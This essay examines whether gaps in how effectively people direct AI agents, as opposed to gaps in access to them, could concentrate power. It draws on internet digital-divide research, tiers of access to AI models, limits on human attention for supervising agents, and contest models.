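# Measuring AI-driven power concentration through differences in effective use rather than access

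## Access, effective use and power: the question and its terms

Two people who pay for the same AI subscription can get very different amounts of work out of it. Suppose Ruth and Dana are both bookkeepers. Ruth types in a few questions a day, about what a tax form means or how to word an awkward letter. Dana has five AI systems working on long tasks. Some reconcile her clients' accounts, others draft letters about the errors, and she spends the morning checking their work. She can take on several times as many clients as Ruth, at lower fees. In ten years she might control most of the bookkeeping business in the county and sit on the committee that writes the rules for the trade.

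That story does not require unequal access. Concern about the "digital divide", the gap between people who have and use digital technology and those who do not, began with who had a computer and an internet connection. As the internet spread, gaps in skill and depth of use remained, and some outlasted the gap in connections. AI may follow the same path, and it may go further, because an AI system can do much of the work itself, whereas a web page mostly helped a person do it. Could power become concentrated among the people who direct AI systems well, even if everyone has access to them?

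### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Dana uses agents and Ruth uses a chatbot, though both may run on the same model (the underlying trained program).

Access means being able to use an AI system at all, and at a given quality and quantity. Effective use means getting the result one wants from a system one already has access to. *AI and the new inequality question* (Aghnia, 2026) draws nearly the same line for the workplace, between who has the tools and who can turn them into reliable outcomes. Effective use depends on what a person wants. Ruth wanted to know what the tax form meant and found out, so by this definition she used the system effectively, even though she asked little of it.

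Dana has more leverage, which is the useful work or influence a person gets per unit of their own time. If an hour of instructing and checking produces accounts that would have taken her ten hours by hand, her leverage is ten. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that one of them had carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase for the payments company Stripe in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. That describes the model's speed. Calculating the leverage of Stripe's engineers would also require the hours they spent setting up the job and reviewing the result, which are easy to overlook.

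Power is the ability to get one's way against others, or to decide matters for them. Leverage need not turn into power, since Dana could spend her free afternoons gardening. Power is also relative in a way that work is not. If every bookkeeper in the county learned to direct agents as she does, clients would get their accounts sooner, but no bookkeeper would gain an advantage over the others.

Concentration means that few people or bodies hold a large share of something. It is easy to mistake for inequality, but the two can differ widely. Suppose half of a country's million workers have learned to direct agents and each produce ten units of work a day, while the others each produce one. The skilled half then produces 91% of all output. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.41. Yet nobody produces more than two millionths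 of the total, and half a million equally productive competitors would struggle to dictate to anyone unless they organised or worked for the same employer. If one person instead produced a tenth of all output and the other 999,999 split the rest evenly, the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.10, but output would be far more concentrated.

Evidence that some people use AI far more than others does not show that they gain more from it, and even if they do, power may not be concentrating. Some terms in the literature do not make these distinctions. For example, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use "agentic inequality" for disparities in power, opportunity and outcomes that stem from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in the agents' capabilities.

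### Three levels of the digital divide

The first-level divide is the gap in access. Researchers first measured it by counting subscriptions and devices, and by that count it has narrowed for decades without closing. In 2023 about 67% of the world's people used the internet and 2.6 billion did not; the share online was 89% in Europe and 37% in Africa. These counts leave out the quality of connections. Inequality in bandwidth per person rose in 2003 and 2004, when the first households got broadband while others stayed on slower lines, and fell as fast connections became common. A gap in access can therefore reopen each time a better product arrives, even while the number of people with no connection falls.

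The second-level divide covers differences in skill and kind of use among people who have access. One person compares mortgage offers online and spots the fraudulent one, while another gives up on the tax office's website. Agents require somewhat different skills. A user has to decide which jobs to hand over, describe them well enough that the agent does what the user intended, and notice when work that looks finished is wrong. Ruth and Dana differ at this level. But people who use AI differently do not always differ in skill. A retired teacher who asks a chatbot only for recipes may have nothing she wants to delegate, and a count of her messages would look much like that of someone who wants to delegate but doesn't know how.

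The third-level divide covers differences in what people gain from the same access and use. Two programmers of equal skill might each build the same application with agents over a weekend, but only one earns anything from it because the other lacks former colleagues who would buy it and savings to live on until they did. Money, contacts, reputation and professional licences all affect gains in this way, and so does holding an office, which matters most for power. A student and a minister's adviser may direct agents equally well to draft a bill, but only the adviser's draft has much chance of becoming law.

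### Where access to AI stands in late 2026

People who compare AI to the internet usually assume that access eventually evens out and differences in use then become visible. For AI, how well this assumption holds depends on whether access means any use at all, paid tiers with higher limits, or the strongest models.

Any use at all is the easiest to achieve. Anthropic offers a free plan, and it had deployed one of its newest models to hundreds of millions of people within three days of launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But a free plan requires an internet connection, so people who are offline are excluded here too.

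Paid Claude plans give different levels of access to the Fable models, the strongest Claude models on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, as of early December 2026, the free plan does not include them, and Pro subscribers can use them only by buying extra credits. Subscribers to the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on them at no extra cost, but the Fable models use up that allowance faster than other Claude models do. In a company, access also depends on the employer. On Enterprise plans, the newest version, Fable 5.2, stays off until an administrator enables it or a week has passed, and an administrator can opt out altogether.

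These rules matter most to people who run agents, because agents process a lot of text. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable 5.2 pay $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A token is a unit of text, usually a little shorter than a word. An agent that reads ten million tokens and writes one million in a day would cost $120. Ruth would never notice these prices, but Dana, with five agents, might pay $600 a day or switch to a weaker model. If both have a Pro plan and Dana buys credits, they have the same subscription but different access. Researchers can use payment records to estimate what share of households pay for AI, but that share alone does not show which models or limits the households are paying for. Launch announcements don't help much either.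 Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as available to all users, although the free plan does not include it. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) more carefully described it as available to all "eligible" users.

Money alone does not buy access to the strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to make it generally available, citing the large increase in its capabilities in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

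The restriction on that level of ability lasted nine weeks. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners only. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in April the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had since added a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.

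Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and that Fable's performance in the rest is effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. The two models are equivalent for Dana, but they were far apart for a biologist, because at launch Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology and chemistry. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. These scientists may have been better at using AI than a university laboratory on Fable 5, but they also had a different product, and an outsider comparing the two groups' output might well have put the whole difference down to skill.

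Access can also be withdrawn. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, and the company responded by disabling both models for every customer. The government first let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide at the end of the month (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Deciding who may use a tool that others rely on is power in the sense defined above. The government and Anthropic held that power because they controlled access, and customers' skill with agents made no difference to it.

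The same arrangement remains in late 2026 for the next generation of models. Organisations with projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes, and other customers get Fable 5.2. OpenAI similarly said in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

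Besides the restricted models, AI companies have models that no customer can use. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than Mythos 5, which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and which it had no plans to release. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell. The improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. By November the gap between internal and public models seems to have grown. In Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Staff were arguing over whether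 to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills's sources are anonymous, but one of her examples is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians elsewhere did not have that model, however well they could direct agents.

Neither company has committed to keeping its best models internal. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If they did keep their best models internal, access to the most capable agents would stop evening out, and the people who had them would be the employees of a few firms. That would concentrate access, and possibly power, however skill changed among everyone else.

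To study effective use, researchers have to compare people who have equal access, meaning the same model, the same limits, and the same safeguards on the kind of work in question. Suppose a survey finds that lawyers hand twenty tasks a week to agents and their clerks hand over two. If the lawyers have premium seats and the clerks have the free plan, part of the gap comes from the difference in plans, and nobody can tell from the survey how much. The cause matters because training the clerks would do little to close a gap that comes from their plan, just as upgrading the plan would do little if the gap comes from skill.

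Comparing only people on the same plan helps separate use from access, but it introduces a small bias because people choose their plans. Dana would move up to Max because she keeps running into her limits, so a sample of Max subscribers contains mostly people like her, and differences in use will look smaller in that sample than in the population. An experiment can avoid this bias by giving everyone the same system. Usage logs and payment records come from people who chose their own plans, so a gap in use that appears in them may partly be a gap in access unless someone has ruled that out.

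## Historical studies: what happened to skill and use gaps as the internet spread

*Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai 2002) separated skill from access by testing everyone at a university campus with a fast internet connection. In 2001, the sociologist Eszter Hargittai asked a random sample of 54 internet users from the suburbs of a New Jersey county to find five things on the web: local cultural events, music to listen to, tax forms, art by children, and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. They could choose a PC or a Mac and use the browser they knew. Hargittai sat behind them and recorded the screen but gave no help. She set no time limit and encouraged people to try again when they said they couldn't do a task.

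Half of the participants (27 people) completed all five tasks, 17 completed four, and ten completed three or fewer. Nearly everyone found the music and the tax forms (94% each), but only 61% found the comparison of candidates. Speed varied much more than success. Among those who completed every task, the fastest needed two and a half minutes in total and the slowest needed thirty.

Age and experience predicted who did well. People in their twenties completed an average of 4.7 of the five tasks and spent 8 minutes on all five, while the three people over 70 completed 3.3 and spent 24 minutes. People who had been online for two years or less completed 3.2 tasks, compared with about 4.5 for both those with three to six years' experience and those with more. The first couple of years seem to have mattered most for success, although people with more than six years' experience were faster than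 those with three to six. But Hargittai didn't follow the same people over time, and the newcomers were more than ten years older on average, so some of their trouble may have come from age.

People without a college degree were about as skilled as people with graduate degrees, and those who had stopped at a bachelor's degree did worst. Some of the people without degrees were students, who use the web a lot, but the eight who weren't students still did better than the college graduates. Eight people are too few to support a conclusion about education in either direction. Hargittai's results are good evidence that people with identical equipment differed a lot in what they could do with it, but they are only weak evidence about who the skilled people were.

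Hargittai tested everyone once, so she couldn't see whether the slow ones caught up. She thought they might learn with time, or might get discouraged, spend less time online and stay slow. Her later work suggests that practice did not remove the differences. *Digital Na(t)ives?* (Hargittai, 2010) found that young adults, whom many people assumed to be uniformly good with computers, differed in their online abilities even after controlling for access and experience. *From Internet Access to Internet Skills* (Hargittai, Piper and Morris) found considerable variation among older Americans who were already online. If the gap were only between generations, differences within each generation should have been small.

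### Time online and kinds of use

*Internet adoption and usage patterns are different* (Goldfarb and Prince, 2008) analysed a survey of 18,439 Americans and found that richer and better educated people were more likely to have the internet by December 2001. Among people who had it, though, those with lower incomes and less education spent more time online.

If hours online were a measure of benefit, the digital divide would have reversed, because poorer internet users spent more time online than richer ones. Goldfarb and Prince considered four explanations. Poorer users might have more leisure, they might find online activities more useful, or the few who paid for a connection might be unusually keen. The fourth, which fitted best, was the opportunity cost of leisure time, meaning the value of whatever else a person could be doing. Once someone has paid the monthly subscription, another hour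 online costs almost no money. But a lawyer who could bill a client for that hour, or spend it at a concert she can easily afford, gives up more than a shop assistant does.

Ten years later the same pattern turned up in the Netherlands, where nearly everyone had access. *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2014) reports a 2011 survey of 1,481 people. Highly educated people spent about 49 minutes a day less online in their spare time than people with little education, after adjusting for age, income, employment and other characteristics. The average was 3.1 hours a day. People with disabilities spent an hour and a half more than people with jobs. The survey left out time online at work, where a highly educated person may well spend most of the day on the internet.

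Van Deursen and van Dijk also asked survey respondents how often they did 20 things online, on a five-point scale from "never" to "daily", and grouped most of these activities into seven types. Highly educated people scored about a quarter of a point higher than people with little education on looking for information, and 0.2 higher on personal development, such as taking online courses and applying for jobs. They scored half a point lower on gaming and 0.2 lower on social interaction. Van Deursen and van Dijk concluded that people of higher status use the internet in more beneficial ways.

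That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small differences. Education made no significant difference to how often people read news, shopped or pursued hobbies online. Age mattered far more. People over 65 scored 0.8 lower than people under 30 on personal development and 1.3 lower on social interaction. The researchers also decided in advance which activities were beneficial. They didn't ask whether the people taking courses got better jobs, or whether the people playing games wanted better jobs. Someone who plays games with friends every evening may, like Ruth with her tax form, be using the technology quite effectively.

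Time spent online is a poor measure of benefit, for reasons that also apply to AI. People can spend the same number of hours applying for jobs or playing cards. Those with less to do, or who can't afford other activities, spend more hours on anything cheap. Unskilled people also take longer to do the same things. Hargittai's slowest successful participant took twelve times as long as the fastest to get the same five results, so a log of minutes online would have shown that person as a twelve times heavier user.

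AI agents make this worse. If Dana learns to explain a reconciliation job properly the first time, she might spend ten minutes on it instead of an hour while the agent runs for the rest of the morning. A researcher who saw only her minutes in the application would think she was losing interest.

### Who earned more

Until about 2005, according to the overview *Digital Divide*, researchers mostly described who had access and either ignored its effects or assumed that people without it would lose out. The effects are hard to measure because people and firms that adopt a technology early tend to differ from the rest anyway, so if early adopters earn more, the technology may not be the cause.

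Norway's broadband rollout offered a way around this. The government wanted broadband everywhere at a uniform price, but limited funding meant the infrastructure reached the country's 428 municipalities at different times between 2000 and 2007. Mountains, fjords and existing roads and tunnels strongly influenced the order. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) checked whether the timing followed local industry, the mix of workers, or earlier growth in wages and jobs. They found only that more urban places were ahead until 2002, and accounting for this barely changed their results. They could then compare wages and output in a municipality before and after broadband arrived with those in municipalities that didn't have it yet.

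Akerman and colleagues estimate that a ten-point rise in the percentage of a municipality's households that could get broadband raised the wages of college graduates there by about 0.2% and lowered the wages of people who hadn't finished high school by about 0.1%. By 2007, they estimate, the expansion had raised graduates' hourly wages by 1.8% and lowered everyone else's by 0.6%, though the loss for non-graduates as a whole is small enough to be chance. Graduates earned about 30% more per hour than non-graduates that year, so on these estimates broadband accounted for roughly a tenth of the gap.

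Akerman and colleagues estimated that only around 20% of the increase in graduates' contribution to output from broadband went into their wages, at least in the short run. Firms kept most of the rest. The firms that adopted broadband soonest already had many graduates and computers.

This is probably the best causal evidence that an internet technology raised some people's incomes more than others'. But "skilled" in this paper means having a college degree, and Akerman and colleagues didn't test how well workers could use the internet. They attribute the difference to the jobs people did. Broadband helped with problem solving and complex communication, which graduates were more often paid to do, and it replaced some of the routine work that other people did. An engineer who was bad at searching the web could have gained because her firm could now exchange drawings with a client in minutes,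 while a warehouse worker who was good at it would have gained nothing, at least at work.

The American evidence has a similar problem. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) compared business investment in advanced internet technology (applications well beyond email and browsing) with local wage growth from 1995 to 2000. Investment was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6% of counties, which already had high incomes, large and educated populations, and industries that used a lot of information technology. Elsewhere, investment and wage growth appeared unrelated. In a 2009 working paper, Forman and colleagues estimated that advanced internet technology explained over half of the difference in wage growth between these counties and all others.

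Greenstein suspected that the internet raised wages in some counties and not others because the richer cities had sophisticated companies that knew how to take advantage of it, according to CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012). This would be a difference in effective use among firms. The explanation is plausible, but the counties that benefited had wealth, graduates, large populations and technology companies all at once, and any of these might have been responsible. The technology boom of the late 1990s would also have raised wages in these places.

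The gain was less concentrated than the 6% figure suggests, because those counties were populous and held a good deal more than 6% of Americans. The wage growth increased inequality between places, but none of these economists tried to determine whether it also concentrated power.

### Two centuries of technology

The internet is one technology, and the studies of it cover a few years in rich countries. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to mobile phones, in 139 countries over two hundred years. If one plots the number of telephones in a country, relative to the size of its economy, against time, the curve has roughly the same shape everywhere. In some countries the curve is further to the right because telephones arrived later, a delay Comin and Mestieri call the adoption lag. In others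 it is lower because people used fewer telephones, even decades after telephones arrived. They call the height of the curve the intensity of use.

Newer technologies reached countries faster. Spindles took 130 years on average to reach a country and the internet took 6, and delays fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones. But the gap in how intensively countries used technologies widened. On the trend that Comin and Mestieri estimate, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1980 only about 25% as intensively. Individual technologies vary a lot around that trend. Internet use averaged 47% of the Western level across the 42 countries with usable estimates, Western ones included, which matches the average for all technologies.

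Western countries were 1.9 times as rich per person as the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of delays in adopting technology and intensity of use into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three quarters of the increase in this gap. Delays explain a good part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

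Comin and Mestieri measure "intensity of use" by quantities such as tonnes of steel from a type of furnace, or the number of computers in a country. If one country has a computer for every second person and another has one for every twentieth, most of the difference in intensity is a gap in access. Intensity can also be low because of taxes, bad roads or a lack of credit, and they explicitly decline to say why it diverged. Their findings show that a gap can persist after a technology has arrived everywhere, but they don't establish that skill kept it open, so they aren't proof that AI will have a lasting "use gap".

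The choice of measure can even reverse the result. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the intensity gap widens for inventions before 1990 but narrows for the newer ones, which are the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. For 4G, developing economies scored 135% of the level of advanced economies. (A score above 100% is possible because the model compares coverage with the size of the economy.) On the same scale, the internet scored 44%. But the mobile networks were measured by how many people live within range of the signal, so a farmer who lives near a mast but has no phone counts. The mobile results therefore show that signals spread quickly to poor countries, but they don't measure how many people there used them.

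### Which gaps closed

The share of American adults who regularly went online rose from roughly 30% to 80% in about fifteen years, according to Messy Matters' *The New Digital Divide*, but at the end of that period only about 70% of Black adults and 40% of people over 65 were online. Access also depended on more than a connection. *The first-level digital divide shifts from inequalities in physical access* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2019) argues that access remained a problem even in the Netherlands because people had unequal equipment.

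Some skills stopped mattering because engineers made them unnecessary. When Hargittai wrote, people often had to install extra software before a website would work, and she suggested that educated people were better placed to do it. Browsers now play music and video without extra software, and phones let people do the most common tasks with a single tap. Somebody who couldn't find music online in 2001 would almost certainly find it today. It is less clear that easier devices would have helped as much with comparing candidates. Search engines have improved a great deal, but a person still has to think of looking for a page that compares candidates, and then judge whether it is fair.

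In the chapter *Usage Gaps*, van Dijk predicted that differences in access and skill might partly disappear while differences in use would persist and perhaps grow. He and van Deursen later argued that differences by age would probably fade, as young users grew older and older people took up social media and games, but that differences by education would last longer. This is reasonable, but lasting differences by education needn't be due to skill. People with degrees more often have jobs for which an online course is useful, and more money to spend on what they find online. Those differences existed before the internet, and it would be surprising if they had vanished when people went online.

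The evidence that online skill produced unequal results is incomplete, because none of these studies measured both skill and what people gained from it. Hargittai measured only skill, Akerman and colleagues measured gains but used education in place of online skill, and van Deursen and van Dijk measured only how often people did various things online. To show that skill mattered separately, a study would have to test people's online skill, then see who did better in life among people with similar education, income and jobs. Without that, online skill may have been mostly a sign of advantages people already had.

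### Predictions for AI

If AI follows the same path as the internet, gaps in whether people use it should close faster than gaps in how much work they get from it. Even after several years, a minority should still delegate much more to AI than others on the same plan and in similar jobs. If gaps in depth of use close about as quickly as gaps in basic use, the analogy with the internet is wrong, or at least too pessimistic.

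New users should catch up with experienced ones on common tasks within a year or two, as they practice and interfaces get simpler. The gap should last longest on work where the user has to decide what to ask for and notice when the answer is bad. Researchers could check this by using usage logs to compare how often newcomers and veterans succeed on the same kinds of task, though they would have to account for newcomers who quit.

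Hours spent with AI are probably a poor measure of what people gain from it, and people who spend more time may even gain less. Many of the heaviest chatbot users probably have a lot of spare time and use chatbots for company or entertainment. Message counts have the same weakness, because someone who words a request badly has to send more messages.

The largest gains should go to people and firms that already have something AI makes more valuable, such as expertise or a list of customers, and firms should keep more of the gain than their workers do. This is the least certain of the predictions. Broadband benefited graduates because it helped with abstract work and replaced routine work, but AI agents can do a lot of abstract work themselves. They might make a degree less valuable and give a clerk without one the abilities of a junior lawyer. Experiments can test whether less expert people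 gain more when everyone has the same system, but only records of wages and profits can show whether the clerk or her employer gets the money.

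## Theory: how differences in use could concentrate power, and why they might not

The studies of the internet found lasting gaps in skill and some effects on wages, but they did not explain how either could give a few people power over everyone else. Sharp and colleagues try to explain this for AI agents with their framework of agentic inequality. The August 2026 version of their paper argues that agents could deepen existing divides or reduce them.

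### Agentic inequality

Sharp and colleagues divide agentic inequality into differences in availability, quality and quantity. An agent is available to someone if a company offers it where they live, the law allows it, and they can afford it and work out how to use it. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which tools it can use, and how it tends to behave. An aggressive agent might do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality. For example, an agent that can't log in to the tax office's system can advise someone about a return but can't file it.

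Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a stronger one, particularly if they use different models or tools, but near-identical agents tend to duplicate each other's work. Running more agents also costs more money, and Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone won't close the gap. If the price halves, someone with a hundred times Ruth's budget can still run a hundred times as many agents.

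Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to treat agents as unlike earlier technology. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool, and agents can bid, plan and negotiate against each other on behalf of their users, which earlier tools such as spreadsheets could not do.

The comparison with a workforce also gives a reason to think AI might not concentrate power. Rich people and large firms have always had staff, so cheap agents might be most helpful to people who never had any. Agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now give up on the paperwork, compare prices for shoppers, and let a small firm run operations that used to need a large payroll. But a company could use the same abilities to manipulate its customers or flood a public consultation with comments. People with few alternatives would also depend more on agents and suffer more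 when the service failed.

The user's skill has only a minor place in this framework. Sharp and colleagues list digital literacy among the things that determine whether someone can use an agent at all. They accept that people with equal access can benefit very differently, because some know more about the work or use agents more strategically. But they treat these as complements to the three main dimensions, and they suggest that technical skill may matter less as interfaces improve. They propose measuring rates of agent use by income and place, the gap in performance between free and premium agents, and how agents of different ability fare against each other. None of these measures would detect the difference between Ruth and Dana if they lived in the same town and had the same income and plan.

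But the number of agents someone can use depends on skill as well as money. A person who can afford fifty agents but can keep track of only five has, in practice, only five.

### Attention as the limit

Suppose each hour of an agent's work requires a person to spend a fraction v of an hour giving instructions, checking the result and fixing mistakes. One person can then direct 1/v agents at once. If v is 0.1, or six minutes, she can direct ten agents. If she halves that to three minutes, she can direct twenty.

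Saving three minutes of review time helps a skilled user much more than a beginner. Cutting review from 30 minutes to 27 raises the number of agents one person can supervise from 2 to 2.2, while cutting it from six minutes to three raises the number from 10 to 20. Small differences in skill could therefore produce large differences in leverage among the best users, even though they hardly matter among beginners.

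The idea is older than AI agents. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood studied people who controlled several simulated robots in search tasks. They measured the leverage of human attention by dividing the time a robot worked usefully after a command by the time the user had to spend on it. But they found that this ratio was too simple, because a user with more robots spends longer deciding which one needs attention next and remembering what it was doing.

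If each agent needs more of a person's time as others are added, 1/v is an upper bound on the number of agents that person can direct when v is measured with a single agent. Suppose Dana needs six minutes per agent-hour with one agent, and every additional agent adds 18 seconds to the time each one needs. She can then direct between seven and eight agents, not the ten that 1/v gives. Halving the six minutes would raise her limit only to about ten.

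Trust also affected how long users left a robot alone. Olsen and Wood first estimated how long a user could ignore a robot by measuring how long it ran before it got stuck. The estimates were too high because users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming or doubted the robot's abilities. Two people on the same AI plan might likewise differ in how long they leave an agent alone because one trusts it more, and that trust may or may not be justified.

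Some decisions may take time however good the AI is. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models managers whose AI tools shorten the routine part of supervising each worker but not the rest, such as an editor's decision whether to run a contested story. If the rest takes a share f of a manager's time per worker, the size of her team approaches a limit of 1/f as the tools improve.

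This would make the gap between Ruth and Dana temporary. Suppose Dana spends 3 minutes per agent-hour and Ruth spends 12, and each spends one of those minutes on decisions that AI can't shorten. Dana can direct 20 agents and Ruth 5. If better AI cuts the rest of their time by 90%, Dana can direct 50 and Ruth about 29, and eventually both approach 60. But if Ruth's decisions take four minutes, she will never get past 15. Farach's results on pay follow the same pattern. If every manager has the same floor, AI raises inequality among managers for a while and then the inequality disappears. Differences in floors determine how much inequality remains in the long run. He has not measured any floors, and he notes that extending the model to people who supervise agents would need a separate test.

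The same arithmetic applies to who makes decisions inside a company. If each manager can supervise ten people, a company with 10,000 workers needs 1,111 managers in four layers. If each can supervise a hundred, it needs only 101 managers in two layers, and each of them makes decisions for far more people.

But attention also limits concentration. To produce a tenth of the output of a country with a million workers, one person would have to direct about 111,000 agents, assuming an agent-hour is worth an hour of ordinary work. She would have about a thirtieth of a second to review each agent-hour. She could hire people to direct agents for her, but then her advantage would come more from money and management than from her own skill with AI.

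Or she could stop checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of automating work to fall much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on human time. Firms then have a private incentive to deploy work that nobody has checked, and the errors may harm others. Using AI to check AI doesn't fully solve the problem, since the models may share blind spots. This makes v hard to interpret, because a person can lower it by getting better at checking or by checking less, and a count of agent-hours would look the same in both cases. A big firm that can pay for its mistakes can risk checking less than a sole trader whom one mistake would ruin.

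Differences in attention could explain lasting gaps in leverage only if people on the same plan spent different amounts of time per agent-hour on work of the same standard, and if those differences survived better models. People would also need more useful jobs than they can supervise. If most people stop at two agents because they have only two jobs to delegate, reviewing faster would only give them more free time. Olsen and Wood had this problem with robots, because three robots sent to a single target reached it no sooner than one.

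### Contests and small leads

Leverage turns into power most directly when people want the same thing and only one can have it. Economists often describe such contests with a formula from Gordon Tullock. If one side puts in effort x and the other y, the first side wins with probability x^r / (x^r + y^r). Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the same fraction can also represent the first side's share of a divisible prize, and that lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns are contests of this kind.

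The exponent r describes how much effort matters compared with luck. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) explains that a contest with r near zero is close to a lottery, and that as r grows without limit, the side that puts in more effort always wins. If Dana's agents put in twice the effort of a rival's, she wins 67% of the time at r = 1 and 89% at r = 3. Her share falls with more rivals, but she can still take most of the prize if r is high.

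| Dana's agent effort | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more than one rival's | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| Twice one rival's | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Twice that of each of nine rivals | 18% | 47% | 99% |

In the bottom row, Dana directs no more agents at r = 10 than at r = 1, but her share of the county's clients rises from under a fifth to nearly all. Concentration therefore depends on the kind of contest as well as the gap in use. Competition for bookkeeping clients is probably noisy, since people often hire whoever a relative recommends. An auction in which the highest bid wins is much less noisy.

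Skill can also help when both sides use the same number of agents. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula in which one side is better at turning effort into wins. If Dana and a rival each run five agents on the same model and she wins two thirds of the time, she wins twice as often as the rival, and skill is one possible reason.

Hirshleifer also proposed a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. The choice of formula matters a great deal as agents become cheaper and people use more of them. Suppose Dana has 20 agents to her rival's 10, and a few years later she has 200 to his 100. Under the ratio formula with r = 1, she wins 67% of the time in both cases. Under the difference formula, with a parameter Hirshleifer used for illustration, her chance of winning rises from 60% to 98%. So under the difference formula,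 even if everybody's use grew at the same rate, the people who already used more agents could become more likely to win. I know of no strong reason to prefer either formula for contests between AI agents.

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to fight harder, and that richer contenders pull ahead only when conflict is decisive enough (a high r). For example, a tenant facing eviction may spend every evening on her case while the landlord's staff handle hundreds. Agents could weaken this effect by letting the landlord buy similar persistence, or strengthen it by giving the tenant a competent advocate.

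To estimate r, researchers would need records of many contests that include how much effort each side's agents put in. Under the ratio formula, the odds of winning are (x/y)^r, so plotting the log of the odds against the log of the effort ratio should give a straight line with slope r. Jia and colleagues warn that such estimates suffer from endogeneity because people choose their own effort. For example, a company may spend more on lawsuits it already expects to win. Experiments in which agents face each other can avoid this problem if researchers assign the agents to each side. Even a high r would lead to lasting concentration only if losers failed to catch up and winners could use one victory to help win the next, for instance by spending the fees from new clients on more agents.

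### Practice

Differences could also grow because people learn by doing. Someone who delegates a lot to AI gets better at it, finds that more jobs are worth delegating, and delegates more. Lin (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, describes such a loop in workplaces with reliable AI and organisational support, while people with tight usage limits or little training ask only occasional questions and learn less. Lin doesn't test this idea.

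How far the gap widens depends on how quickly practice stops helping. Suppose each doubling of a person's total practice cuts the time she needs to direct each agent-hour of work by 20%. If Dana has always practised ten times as much as Ruth, she can direct about 2.1 times as many agents, and the ratio stays there as long as both keep up their habits. Dana could increase her lead only by practising even more relative to Ruth, and her time is limited. Among Hargittai's web users, too, success levelled off after a few years' experience. New models may also make some of Dana's skills useless.

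Money has no such ceiling. If Dana's early clients pay for more agents, which bring in more clients, her advantage can keep growing long after she has stopped getting better at writing instructions. Her skill might start the process and then matter very little. Sharp and colleagues mention this kind of compounding, known as the Matthew effect, as a risk of unequal access to agents.

Practice with agents may also fail to teach the most important skill, which is checking their work. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of people who can check the results. An older bookkeeper can spot errors in a set of accounts because she has prepared thousands of sets herself. If agents prepare all the accounts, her apprentice may become quick at delegating without learning to recognize mistakes. The older bookkeeper's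 advantage would then grow as her skill became rarer, at least until she retired or AI companies trained models on what she knows.

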